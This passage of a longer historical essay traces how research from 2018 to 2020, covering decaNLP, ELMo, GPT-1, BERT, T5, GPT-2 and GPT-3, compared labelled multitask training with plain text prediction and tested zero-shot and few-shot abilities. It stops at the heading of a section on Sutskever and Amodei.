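An older argument did imply that a good enough text predictor could perform tasks without being trained on them. It starts from the equivalence of prediction and compression. A program can store a text in fewer bits by giving short codes to likely words and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal code for a word with probability p has −log₂ p bits, which is the prediction loss expressed in bits. In the earlier example about Anna and the museum in Vienna, the seven predictions had a total loss of 14.0, or about 20 bits. If all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary were equally likely, the same seven would take about 109 bits.

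In work published in 1996, Jürgen Schmidhuber compressed text with a neural network that predicted the next character. In 1999 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test for artificial intelligence. He reasoned that a program that could calculate the true probability of every conversation people might have could answer a question as a person would, by comparing the probabilities of the possible replies. It could therefore pass Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by exchanging messages. In 2006 Marcus Hutter started a contest for compressing an extract of Wikipedia because he believed that compressing human knowledge well requires intelligence.

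Mahoney's argument anticipated zero-shot use, since it holds that the ability to answer questions follows from prediction alone, without any labelled questions. However, it concerns a perfect predictor. It gives no reason to expect that a program with a slightly lower loss will answer questions slightly better, and it doesn't show which abilities will appear first or how large a network they will need.

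Hutter's contest also gave entrants little reason to build large networks. The extract was small, and the size of the decompression program counted towards the result, so a large network trained beforehand on other text would have lost. Radford and colleagues mention the contest's Wikipedia text only as one of the small benchmarks used in earlier work. They note that scores on such datasets depend mainly on regularization, the techniques that keep a network from memorising its training text. They chose the much larger collection of Amazon reviews instead.

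## 2018 and 2019: labelled task mixtures compared with language modelling

In June 2018, two research teams published different plans for a general language system. A team at the software company Salesforce trained one network on ten labelled tasks together. A team at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next token in thousands of unpublished books, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task. Over the next year and a half, two other groups ran controlled comparisons, changing the training tasks but keeping the network design the same.

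### Ten tasks as question answering

In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) combined ten existing datasets under the name decaNLP and rewrote every example as a question, a context and an answer. For translation, the question is "What is the translation from English to German?", the context is an English sentence and the answer is the German one. The other tasks were answering questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, summarising news, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment, labelling semantic roles, extracting facts such as who illustrated a book, tracking what a restaurant customer wants, turning requests into database queries, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. The largest dataset had 840,000 training examples and the smallest had 80.

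Kaiser and colleagues' 2017 network used fixed commands such as "To-English" to select a task. McCann and colleagues used questions in ordinary words, which can be rephrased or changed to ask for something else. They hoped that this would let a network "generalize to completely new tasks through different but related task descriptions". They were therefore aiming at zero-shot use, which they expected to reach through labelled tasks.

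Their network had no parts reserved for particular tasks. It wrote its answer one word at a time, and each word could come from the context, the question or a general vocabulary. The probability of a word w was

p(w) = γ × p_vocabulary(w) + (1 − γ) × [λ × p_context(w) + (1 − λ) × p_question(w)]

where γ and λ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes anew for each word. In sentiment analysis, the question contains the permitted answers, "positive" and "negative". Suppose γ and λ are both 0.1, and "positive" has a probability of 0.9 among the words of the question and zero elsewhere. Its overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. For translation, γ has to be high, because an English sentence rarely contains the German words. The network learned these settings from the answers alone, and in the samples that McCann and colleagues checked, it produced German words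 only when the question asked for German.

### One network against ten

Each of the ten tasks in decaNLP has a score out of 100, and the scores add up to a total out of 1,000. For comparison, McCann and colleagues also trained a separate network of the same design for each task.

| Task | Ten separate networks | One network, all tasks from the start | One network, question answering first |
|---|---|---|---|
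| Question answering | 75.5 | 70.8 | 74.3 |
| Translation | 25.5 | 16.1 | 13.7 |
| Summarising | 24.0 | 23.9 | 24.6 |
| Inference between sentences | 72.8 | 70.5 | 69.2 |
| Sentiment | 88.1 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| Semantic roles | 75.2 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Extracting facts | 15.6 | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| Restaurant dialogue | 84.4 | 80.6 | 84.1 |
| Database queries | 72.6 | 62.0 | 58.7 |
| Pronouns | 52.4 | 48.8 | 48.4 |
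| Total | 586.1 | 562.7 | 571.7 |

Joint training from the start lowered eight of the ten scores. Some of the losses mean little, because the pronoun test, for example, had only 82 questions, and its drop of 3.6 points amounts to three of them. But translation lost more than a third of its score, which was much worse negative transfer than in the earlier experiments. Training on the easier tasks first sharply reduced the total score, while starting with question answering alone, one of the harder tasks, raised it by nine points, although translation became even worse.

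Fact extraction improved a great deal, which best supported the hope of generalising. Its test questions cover kinds of fact that are missing from the training examples, so a network has to rely on the wording of the question. McCann and colleagues also pointed out that the ten separate networks together had ten times as many weights as the joint one. This is a fair defence of joint training as an efficient use of weights, but the joint network was still worse at translation.

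By early 2019 the gap in the totals had almost closed. Socher reported 616.8 for the joint network and 618.2 for the separate ones in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, lecture slides with the same title as the paper he had co-written. Adding CoVe, word representations taken from a network already trained to translate, raised both totals but widened the gap to 25 points. The team then narrowed it by including more tasks in the first phase of training and showing the network more translation examples.

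The near tie depends heavily on one task, extracting facts, on which the joint network scored 47.0 and the separate network scored 27.0. The joint network was about 21 points behind on the other nine tasks combined, including translation, where it scored 21.4 compared with 28.2.

The joint network could also do some new tasks without further training. It correctly classified the sentiment of 82.1% of a set of Amazon reviews and 80.8% of a set of Yelp reviews, although its sentiment training examples had all been film reviews. On a new dataset of sentence pairs with three possible labels, it got 62% right, when guessing would get about a third. It classified sentiment nearly as well when the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" in the question with "happy" and "angry". In one of Socher's examples, the network is told that John had a party but no one came, is asked whether the story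 is sad or happy, and answers "Sad".

These tasks closely resembled ones in the training set, but with new texts or new labels. The network could answer "sad" because it had learned to copy one of the options offered in a question about tone. For tasks that differed more, such as translating English into Czech or finding names, McCann and colleagues had to train the network further. It then learned faster and reached a better final score than a network starting from random weights.

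### Socher's case against a single unsupervised task

Richard Socher, then Salesforce's chief scientist, wrote on one of his slides, "Can a single unsupervised task solve it all? No." On the next line he wrote, "Language clearly requires supervision in nature". He reasoned that language calls for many types of reasoning, including logical, linguistic, emotional and visual, and for both short-term and long-term memory. He also thought that classifying objects had been the one task that blocked progress in computer vision, so a network trained on it was useful for much else. He saw no such task in language. He described the results of pretrained models, including BERT, as "beginning success".

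These reasons show that a general system needs many abilities, but not that one training task can't teach them. Filling a gap in a film review can require an opinion, a fact or a rule of grammar, depending on where the gap is. Socher accepted part of this, since another slide lists language modelling, question answering and dialogue as three "equivalent supertasks" of language processing. Any task can be phrased as a text to continue, just as it can be phrased as a question. He disputed that unlabelled text was enough to train on, and he had some evidence, because the pretrained systems with the best scores still needed labels for each task.

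He gave the lecture on 5 March 2019, as a guest on the Stanford course *Natural Language Processing with Deep Learning*. OpenAI had announced its text predictor GPT-2 in February, with a paper that discussed decaNLP and argued for the opposite conclusion. But the slide may be older than the lecture. CAIDA's *AI & Fundamentals* (2019), an event notice from the University of British Columbia, lists a talk by Socher with the same title on 31 January, before GPT-2 appeared.

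### ELMo, GPT-1 and BERT

The usual measure of progress in these years was GLUE, a set of nine tasks in which a system classifies or compares English sentences. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed it to reward models that share knowledge between tasks, so they included some tasks with few training examples, as few as 634 in the smallest. In their own trials, one model trained on all the tasks together did better than separate models trained for each task, so labelled multitask learning had the lead when the benchmark opened.

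The leading system already used text prediction. Its input came from ELMo, which Peters and colleagues introduced in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018). ELMo gives a word a different vector in each sentence, so "bank" near "river" differs from "bank" near "loan". The vectors come from the internal layers of two language models, one predicting each word from the words before it and the other from the words after it. According to *Generalized Optimal Linear Orders* (2021), a thesis that used ELMo, each model had two LSTM layers, and both were trained on about a billion words. Developers kept ELMo's weights fixed and fed its vectors to a new network for each task. This reduced errors by up to 20% in Peters and colleagues' tests. ELMo also did better than CoVe, whose vectors came from translation, wherever they could compare the two directly.

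With ELMo, the average GLUE score was 64.8 when each task had a separate network and 68.9 with joint training. Some individual scores changed much more. Joint training raised one similarity measure from 55.5 to 72.8 and lowered the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical from 35.0 to 18.9.

OpenAI's GPT-1 raised the record to 72.8. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained a transformer with 12 layers and about 117 million parameters to predict the next token in more than 7,000 books. They chose books because the long continuous passages would let the network learn connections between distant sentences. To adapt it to a task, they added one small output layer and fine-tuned all the weights. During fine-tuning the network also continued to predict text, so the loss was

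loss = task loss + 0.5 × text-prediction loss

This extra term adds a small amount of multitask learning. It helped on the larger datasets, but the average across eight GLUE tasks was slightly higher without it, at 75.0 compared with 74.7. Pretraining made far more difference, as the same transformer trained from random weights on each task's labels averaged 59.9.

On one inference task with only 2,490 examples, GPT-1 scored 56.0%, compared with 61.7% for an LSTM network trained jointly on several tasks. Radford and colleagues thought their model would probably benefit from multitask training too, but they had not tried it.

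They also tested GPT-1 before any fine-tuning. To classify a review, they added the word "very" at the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. They used similar methods for exam questions, pronouns and grammar. Performance rose steadily during pretraining, and they suggested this was because learning to perform many of these tasks improves the network's predictions. They offered this as a hypothesis about why fine-tuning works so well, and gave it about a page of analysis. OpenAI made a similar idea central to GPT-2 eight months later.

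In October 2018, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) raised the GLUE score again, to 80.5. BERT is a transformer trained to fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides. Given "Anna loved the new ___ in Vienna", it can use "in Vienna" as a clue, whereas GPT-1 could use only "Anna loved the new". The smaller version has about 110 million parameters, similar to GPT-1, and the larger one, which set the record, has about 340 million. Like GPT-1, BERT needs only an extra output layer and fine-tuning for each task. But it is designed to label texts and find passages in them, and is unsuited to writing translations or summaries.

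The GLUE score had risen by almost 12 points in a few months, and the two systems responsible had been pretrained on unlabelled text. This made a strong practical case for text prediction, but it was weaker evidence of what caused the gains, because ELMo, GPT-1 and BERT differed in network design, size, training text and prediction task. Replacing GPT-1's transformer with an LSTM, for example, lowered its average score by 5.6 points.

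### Fifty-three encoders

Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018) made the comparison more directly in *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?* The group included Alex Wang and Samuel Bowman, two of the researchers behind GLUE. They trained 53 encoders, networks that turn a sentence into vectors, and tested each on the nine GLUE tasks, for a total of 477 trained models. The figures are from the revised version of July 2019.

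In the main experiment, every encoder was an LSTM with two layers in each direction. The researchers trained each one on a single task or a mixture of tasks, froze its weights, and then trained a small new network on top for each GLUE task. The table shows the average score on the development data, the examples researchers use to check their work before the final test.

| Training of the encoder | Average |
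|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 68.2 |
| English-to-German translation | 68.1 |
| Predicting replies on Reddit | 66.9 |
| Inference between sentences (the best single GLUE task) | 69.1 |
| All nine GLUE tasks | 68.9 |
| Language modelling, 30 million sentences | 70.4 |
| All tasks, including language modelling | 70.4 |

Language modelling was the best single task, but an untrained encoder with random weights came surprisingly close, within about two points of the best score. One reason is that the small networks on top also received the original word representations, which came from ELMo and were already useful. This narrowed the differences between encoders. When the researchers repeated the random-weights experiment five times, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.4, so the gain of 0.7 from training on all the GLUE tasks could be chance. The gain of 2.2 from language modelling is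 much less likely to be. About 70% of it came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score rose from 16.9 to 30.7. Learning to predict words would plausibly help with that task.

GLUE's organisers kept the test answers private and limited the number of attempts, so Wang and colleagues submitted only their best encoders. On this test, the full mixture scored 68.5 and language modelling alone scored 66.5. They noted that the mixture did particularly well on tasks whose test sentences came from different sources than the training sentences. These results are the study's best evidence for adding labelled tasks.

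The mixture contained both of the study's language-modelling datasets, so the result is not evidence that labelled tasks could replace text prediction. At each training step, the researchers picked a task at random, with a probability proportional to the size of its dataset raised to the power of 0.75. With the sizes they list, language modelling would take about 46% of the steps and the nine GLUE tasks together about 4%. Most of the rest would go to translation, Reddit replies and predicting the next sentence.

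A further experiment tested whether labelled tasks could improve a model that had already learned from text. The researchers took the smaller version of BERT, trained it on an intermediate task, and then fine-tuned it for each GLUE task. Intermediate training on all nine GLUE tasks raised the development average from 78.8 to 79.6, but the test score was 77.3, below the 78.4 that Devlin and colleagues had reported without intermediate training. Wang and colleagues attributed the lower test score partly to their limited tuning. Intermediate training on translation reduced the development average to 73.9. They suspected catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task erases what a network learned before.

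The researchers found language modelling the most effective pretraining task and thought that scaling it up was probably the most straightforward way to improve further. Scores were still rising with more text. They also thought poor methods for combining tasks might be holding multitask training back, since mixtures often did no better than their best single task. The whole study took a little over 150 days of computing on one graphics processor, and they lacked the computing resources to adjust the settings for each task.

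### The T5 comparison

Google's T5 project repeated the comparison with a transformer of about 220 million parameters. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) treated every task as generating output text from input text. An input might begin "translate English to German:", and for a classification task the network wrote the label's name. The unlabelled text came from 750 gigabytes of filtered web pages. The researchers removed 15% of the tokens in each passage and trained the network to supply them, much as in BERT.

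Because every task had the same format, multitask training only required mixing the datasets. The difficulty was choosing the proportions. The unlabelled text was so large that sampling by size would leave almost no room for anything else, so the researchers limited the size that any dataset could count for:

share of task m = min(eₘ, K) / Σ min(eₙ, K)

Here eₘ is the number of examples in task m, K is the limit, and the sum is over all the tasks. For example, a mixture might contain unlabelled text, a question-answering set of 87,599 examples and an inference set of 2,490. If K is 524,288, the text counts as that many examples and gets 85.3% of the training, question answering gets 14.3%, and inference gets 0.4%.

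In this experiment, which used the same network throughout, no value of the limit K suited every task. As K rose from 65,536 to about 2 million, the score for translating English into French rose from 35.0 to 37.2, because this dataset was huge and the network needed to train on more of it. The GLUE score peaked at 81.7 when K was 262,144, then fell to 79.8 as K increased further. When every task had an equal share, the GLUE score was 76.1.

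The researchers then compared five ways of training, using a limit of 524,288 for the mixtures. SuperGLUE is a harder successor to GLUE, and SQuAD, which decaNLP also used, is a question-answering set about Wikipedia paragraphs.

| Training | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task alone, no pretraining | 66.2 | 53.0 | 50.3 | 25.9 |
| Unlabelled text, then fine-tuning | 83.3 | 71.4 | 80.9 | 27.0 |
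| Text and labelled tasks mixed, no fine-tuning | 81.4 | 67.3 | 79.8 | 25.2 |
| Text and labelled tasks mixed, then fine-tuning | 83.1 | 71.0 | 80.3 | 27.1 |
| Labelled tasks only, then fine-tuning | 79.9 | 65.4 | 77.4 | 26.8 |

The standard method was to pretrain on unlabelled text and then fine-tune. Ten repetitions of it gave GLUE scores with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so adding labelled tasks to the pretraining made no clear difference to GLUE as long as fine-tuning followed. Leaving out the fine-tuning lowered the score by about two points, and leaving out the unlabelled text lowered it by more than three. Leaving out the unlabelled text did not hurt translation, however. For English to French, the network pretrained only on labelled tasks scored 40.1, slightly above the standard method's 39.8, probably because the unlabelled text was all in English.

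Pretraining on labelled tasks alone did better than Socher's opponents might have expected, providing about four fifths of the improvement in GLUE over no pretraining. However, the pretraining mixture included the tasks on which the researchers then tested the network, and the network with no pretraining had received fewer training steps. In a fairer test of new tasks, the researchers left one task out of the mixture and fine-tuned on it afterwards, which gave a GLUE score of 82.0. But that mixture still contained the unlabelled text, so the test did not show how well labelled tasks alone would have prepared the network for a task it had not seen.

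### Model size and the supply of text

At this scale, predicting text prepared models better than any labelled task or mixture in these two studies, except for translation, though often by only a few points. A reader in 2019 could reasonably have concluded that the best system would combine both methods, as Raffel and colleagues did for their final models. They pretrained on text and labelled tasks together, fine-tuned on each task, and increased training to about a trillion tokens.

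| Parameters | GLUE test score |
|---|---|
| 60 million | 77.4 |
| 220 million | 82.7 |
| 770 million | 86.4 |
| 3 billion | 88.5 |
| 11 billion | 90.3 |

The gain from size is far larger than the differences between most of the training methods. But every model in this series used the mixture, so we can't tell from these models whether the advantage of text prediction would grow or shrink in larger networks. Raffel and colleagues expected larger models to need a greater share of unlabelled text, because they would memorise small labelled datasets more easily. They counted the text as 710,000 examples for the smallest model and 133 million for the largest, while capping two of the translation sets at one million each. As a result, the largest T5 model's pretraining was mostly text prediction.

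Another of their experiments suggests why this was sensible. They pretrained the 220-million-parameter network on smaller portions of the web text, repeating each portion to keep the total amount of training the same. With 64 repetitions, the GLUE score fell only from 83.3 to 82.9. With 4,096 repetitions of about 8 million tokens, it fell to 76.3, and the unusually low training loss suggested that the network was memorising the text. The full web text was large enough that the researchers never had to repeat it, but labelled datasets are small, so a long training run has to repeat them many times and would probably run into the same problem.

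Both studies measured how useful text prediction was as preparation for learning from labelled examples, and neither tested what a text predictor could do without such examples. Wang and colleagues trained a new network on top of each encoder for every GLUE task, and Raffel and colleagues chose to focus on transfer to labelled tasks instead of zero-shot use.

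## 2019 and 2020: GPT-2 and GPT-3 perform tasks without task-specific training

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters trained only to predict the next token of web pages. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, argued that this training was already a form of multitask learning. To test this, they had GPT-2 translate, summarise and answer questions without fine-tuning it for any of these tasks.

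### Tasks written as text

Radford and colleagues described existing systems as "narrow experts". They suspected that these systems performed badly on unfamiliar inputs mainly because each had trained on one task with data from one kind of source. Multitask learning was a promising remedy, but the two most ambitious attempts so far, decaNLP and an early version of Wang, Hula and colleagues' study, had used only 10 and 17 pairs of a dataset and a training objective. For a system learning to handle tasks in general, each pair is a single training example. Learning methods usually need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, so such a system might need that many pairs, which Radford and colleagues thought would be very difficult to create by hand.

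A system with one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. The GPT-2 paper, "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", said that a general system should estimate p(output | input, task), because a user might want the same English sentence translated, summarised or classified. McCann and colleagues had shown with decaNLP that the task, input and output can all be written as text. A translation example becomes one sequence, with the words "translate to french" followed by the English text and then the French text.

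A language model's loss on this sequence can be compared with the loss of a system that trains only on the answers:

text loss = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens), summed over the whole sequence

supervised loss = the same sum, over the French tokens only

The text loss is lowest when the model gives every token its true probability in that context. That model also gives the French tokens their true probabilities, so its supervised loss is as low as possible too. Radford and colleagues wrote that the global minimum of the text objective is also the global minimum of the supervised one. In principle, a language model can therefore learn all of decaNLP's tasks without anyone marking which tokens are the answers.

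Ordinary web pages contain many demonstrations of tasks, though nobody wrote them as training examples. In one page from GPT-2's training text, a man says he hates the word "perfume" but finds it somewhat better in French, as "parfum". A model that knows some French will predict "parfum" better, so training favours learning the translation. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would begin to infer and perform the tasks in its training text because doing so improves its predictions.

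### The limits of a shared minimum

The claim about the minimum is correct, but real networks do not reach it, and away from the minimum the two losses can move in opposite directions. Suppose that one token in 1,000 belongs to a translation, and compare two models with these invented losses:

| | Ordinary text | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.001 |
| Model B | 2.99 | 6.00 | 2.993 |

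Model B has the lower text loss, although it is much worse at translating. A network that is too small to learn everything may therefore reach its lowest loss by neglecting translation. A larger network might have room to learn translation as well, which is a reason to expect size to help. Like Mahoney's argument about a perfect predictor, this one doesn't show how large the network must be or which tasks it will learn first.

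Radford and colleagues called the setting "slightly toy" and wrote that the problem was now whether training could reach the minimum in practice. In preliminary experiments, large enough language models learned several tasks from sequences in this format, but much more slowly than with ordinary supervised training. Web pages are messier than these sequences and seldom name the task, so a model has to infer from context what kind of text should come next.

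### What GPT-2 could do

To collect as many natural demonstrations of tasks as possible, Radford and colleagues gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated well. The resulting dataset, WebText, contained about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. An earlier group had improved its results on one test by choosing web pages that resembled the test questions. Radford and colleagues did not select pages this way because they did not want to assume in advance which tasks the model would perform.

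OpenAI trained four models, the smallest with 117 million parameters. The largest beat the previous best result on seven of eight standard language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. Its perplexity on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, for example, was 35.8, compared with the previous best of 46.5. It did much worse than earlier systems on the One Billion Word Benchmark, with a perplexity of 42.2 against 21.8, probably in part because the benchmark's sentences are in random order.

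In LAMBADA, another of these tests, the model must predict the last word of a passage, which people can guess only after reading a good deal of the passage. GPT-2 got 52.7% right, compared with 19% for earlier language models. Most of its wrong answers could continue the sentence but not end it, since GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word on a web page, whether or not that word ended a sentence. When the researchers prevented it from answering with common words that rarely end a sentence, its score rose to 63.2%.

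The other tasks were further from plain text prediction. Scores are out of 100, and each task has its own measure.

| Task | Prompt | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | Passage, conversation so far, "A:" | 55 | People: 89 |
| Summarising news | Article, "TL;DR:" | 21.4 | Best system: 32.8 |
| Summarising news, no cue | Article | 15.0 | Three random sentences: 21.0 |
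| Factual questions | Solved examples, question | 4.1 | Systems that search documents: 30 to 50 |
| English to French | Solved examples, sentence | 5 | Word-by-word substitution: slightly higher |
| French to English | Solved examples, sentence | 11.5 | Best system without translated pairs: 33.5 |

The CoQA result was the best of these. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems, all of which had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. But it often relied on simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage.

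People on the internet write "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", before a brief summary. Adding it to the prompt raised the summarising score by 6.4 points, so a few characters could change which task the model performed. But the summaries scored barely higher than three random sentences from the article, and they confused details such as how many cars were in a crash.

On factual questions, GPT-2 gave 5.3 times as many right answers as the smallest model, though still very few. It correctly named Charles Darwin as the writer of *On the Origin of Species*, but when asked who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve, it answered "Janet Yellen", a former chair. It was more accurate when it was more confident, and got 63.1% right among the 1% of questions where its confidence was highest. The questions were also hard for Alec Radford, who had thought he was good at trivia. He tried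 100 of them and got 14 right, or 17 by his own more generous count.

The French results surprised the researchers because they had removed non-English pages from WebText. A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the dataset, one part in 4,000. Earlier work on learning to translate without translated pairs had used roughly 500 times as much French. GPT-2 translated better from French to English than from English to French because it was very good at writing English.

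Radford and colleagues called all these tests zero-shot, although the prompts for translation and factual questions contained solved examples. They also checked whether GPT-2's training data, WebText, contained any of the test material. It contained some CoQA passages but none of the questions or answers, and the overlap raised the score by at most about one point.

GPT-2 showed that a network can learn several tasks to some degree by predicting text, but the results were much weaker evidence that anyone could put a language model to practical use without task-specific training. Radford and colleagues wrote that zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able" and that there were undoubtedly many practical tasks on which GPT-2 was no better than random.

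### A model a hundred times larger

By 2020, GPT-2's score on CoQA was more than 35 points behind the best fine-tuned system, and Brown and colleagues wrote that prompting needed to improve substantially to become practical. They considered it plausible that in-context learning would improve strongly with model size, because the loss had fallen smoothly as language models grew and learning from a prompt depends on having many skills stored in the weights.

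GPT-3, their test of this hypothesis, has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and represents each token by 12,288 numbers. Its design is nearly the same as GPT-2's, except that some layers use sparse attention, which covers only some of the earlier positions. All eight models in the series trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of this text came from a heavily filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Another 22% came from an enlarged version of WebText, and the rest from books and Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues sampled more often from the sources they considered better, so the model trained on the Wikipedia text 3.4 times but on less than half of the Common Crawl text.

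Training the largest GPT-3 model took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with tens for GPT-2. (One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 calculations a second.) Its loss followed the trend from smaller models, with at most a slight departure. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3 and gave it each task only through the prompt.

### How the results changed with size

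The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the eight models on five tests, when the prompt includes solved examples. In the fourth test, a model has to recover a word such as "succession" from a version with random symbols or spaces inserted between its letters. In the fifth, it has to restore a word spelled backwards, such as turning "stcejbo" into "objects".

| Parameters | Trivia questions | Last word of a passage | Analogies | Inserted symbols | Reversed words |
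|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 22.0 | 30.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 57.0 | 40.6 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 79.1 | 51.9 | 11.0 | 0.3 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 27.3 | 0.4 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 86.4 | 65.2 | 67.2 | 0.4 |

Trivia scores rose fairly steadily, as might be expected if larger models store more facts. GPT-3 scored 71.2%, compared with 68.0% for a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents. The 11-billion-parameter T5, fine-tuned on the questions but without documents to search, scored 50.1%. College applicants had averaged 57% on the analogies, which came from an American entrance exam.

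Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. GPT-2's researchers had blocked a list of words to stop the model from continuing the sentence, whereas Brown and colleagues showed GPT-3 examples of sentences with a blank at the end. These examples raised the largest model's score by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by about 20. GPT-3 beat the previous best score by 18 points. Other researchers had recently cited slow progress on LAMBADA as evidence that much larger models were not the way forward, because doubling a model's size had raised the score by only 1.5 points.

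Removing inserted symbols improved far more abruptly. Without examples in the prompt, even the largest model managed this only 8% of the time. Brown and colleagues thought such an artificial task was unlikely to appear in the training text, so they took the improvement as a sign that the model really learned it from the prompt, though they could not be certain. (Researchers later proposed several theories of how this happens.)

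GPT-3 also did much better than GPT-2 on the same tasks. With examples in the prompt, it scored 85.0 on CoQA, answered 29.9% of the factual questions, and scored 39.2 on translation from French to English. Its translations improved partly because it was larger and partly because OpenAI had stopped filtering out other languages, which made up 7% of the words in its training text. It scored 32.6 on translation from English to French, well below the 45.6 of the best system trained on translated pairs.

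In another experiment, about 80 people per model tried to distinguish short news articles written by the model from articles written by people. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers put three real articles in the prompt because GPT-3, when given only an opening sentence, often treated it as a tweet and wrote replies.

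Training data that includes so much web text is more likely to contain the test questions. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove such overlaps, but a bug in their filter left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They compared scores on the full tests with scores on only the questions that had no detectable overlap. Most scores hardly changed, but scores on two tests, one of everyday physical knowledge and one of working out whom a pronoun refers to, dropped by about three points, and they marked those results as doubtful.

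### Arithmetic

Brown and colleagues also gave the models ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 problems of each kind, in the form "Q: What is 48 plus 76?" These are GPT-3's results with solved examples in the prompt:

| Problem | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
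| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Three single digits, such as 9 × (7 + 5) | 21.3% |

The model with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems about half the time and every other kind of arithmetic problem less than 10% of the time. The full GPT-3 did better without any examples than any of the smaller models did with them.

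To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the three-digit problems, written with either a symbol or a word for the operation. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of GPT-3's mistakes also looked like errors in calculation, such as failing to carry a 1. The search could have missed problems in other formats, such as columns of figures, but there are a million possible three-digit additions in this test, so memorisation alone is an unlikely explanation. However, the sharp drop in accuracy at four digits shows that GPT-3 had not learned a method that works reliably for numbers of any length.

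### Tasks that stayed near chance

On some tasks, making the model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 made little difference. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 got 49.4% right, when guessing gives 50%, and rewording the prompt in several ways did not help. On a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, all the smaller models scored about 33%, which is chance. GPT-3 did only slightly better on most of that test, but on the third and last round of questions it closed almost half the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned system. No model could reverse the letters of a word.

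GPT-3's reading comprehension was also uneven. It came close to human scores on CoQA but answered only 46.8% of the questions correctly in a set of high-school English exams, compared with 90.0% for the best fine-tuned system. It averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, slightly above the 69.0 of a fine-tuned BERT but well below the record of 89.0. That average included 92.0 on choosing the cause or effect of an event and the 49.4 on word meanings.

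Many of the weak results came from tasks that compare two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues suspected this was because GPT-3, unlike BERT, processes text only from left to right, which may be a handicap when a task requires looking back and forth between two sentences. They did not test this, since all their models worked in one direction.

### What the researchers expected

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post announcing GPT-2, OpenAI reasoned that tasks such as translation and summarising are part of general language modelling, so performance on them should keep rising with more data and computing power. GPT-3 did improve on most of the tasks OpenAI had tested with GPT-2. But OpenAI did not forecast which new abilities would appear or at what model size. Its researchers described GPT-2's results on tasks without fine-tuning as "surprising", and singled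 out the French results in their paper.

Brown and colleagues predicted more specifically that in-context learning would improve strongly with model size, and on average it did. They reported no earlier forecast of when a model would learn three-digit addition, and they described the change between the two largest models as "a significant jump". They found it especially striking that GPT-3 was near chance at comparing sentences despite doing so well on many other tasks. Outside OpenAI, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also called GPT-3's behaviour surprising, and participants in a discussion summarised in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that scale alone had produced such abilities.

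Neither team thought prompting would make fine-tuning unnecessary. Radford and colleagues expected fine-tuning to improve GPT-2's performance and planned to try it on decaNLP and GLUE. They were unsure whether GPT-2's extra size and training text would make up for BERT's advantage of reading in both directions. Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning GPT-3 for later work and guessed that a model of the same size that read in both directions would benefit more from it.

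"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper on GPT-3, also gave reasons to doubt that larger text predictors would be enough. The loss counts every token equally, whether it is a trivial word or the key fact in a sentence. An assistant should perhaps pursue a user's goal instead of predicting text, and a model that has only read about the world lacks much of what people learn by living in it. The paper reported an informal observation that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. It concluded that scaling up prediction alone was "likely to hit limits" and would probably need a different method alongside it. It suggested learning from human judgements of what a model should do, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and training on images as well as text.

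## 2019 to 2023: who had expected it, and how the field changed

Before GPT-3, some people expected a great deal from larger networks, and others argued that these had built-in limits. Their statements from the time are the best evidence of their views, because people who know how things turned out tend to remember having expected it. It also matters whether they predicted a falling loss, general improvement or a particular ability.

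### Sutskever and Amodei

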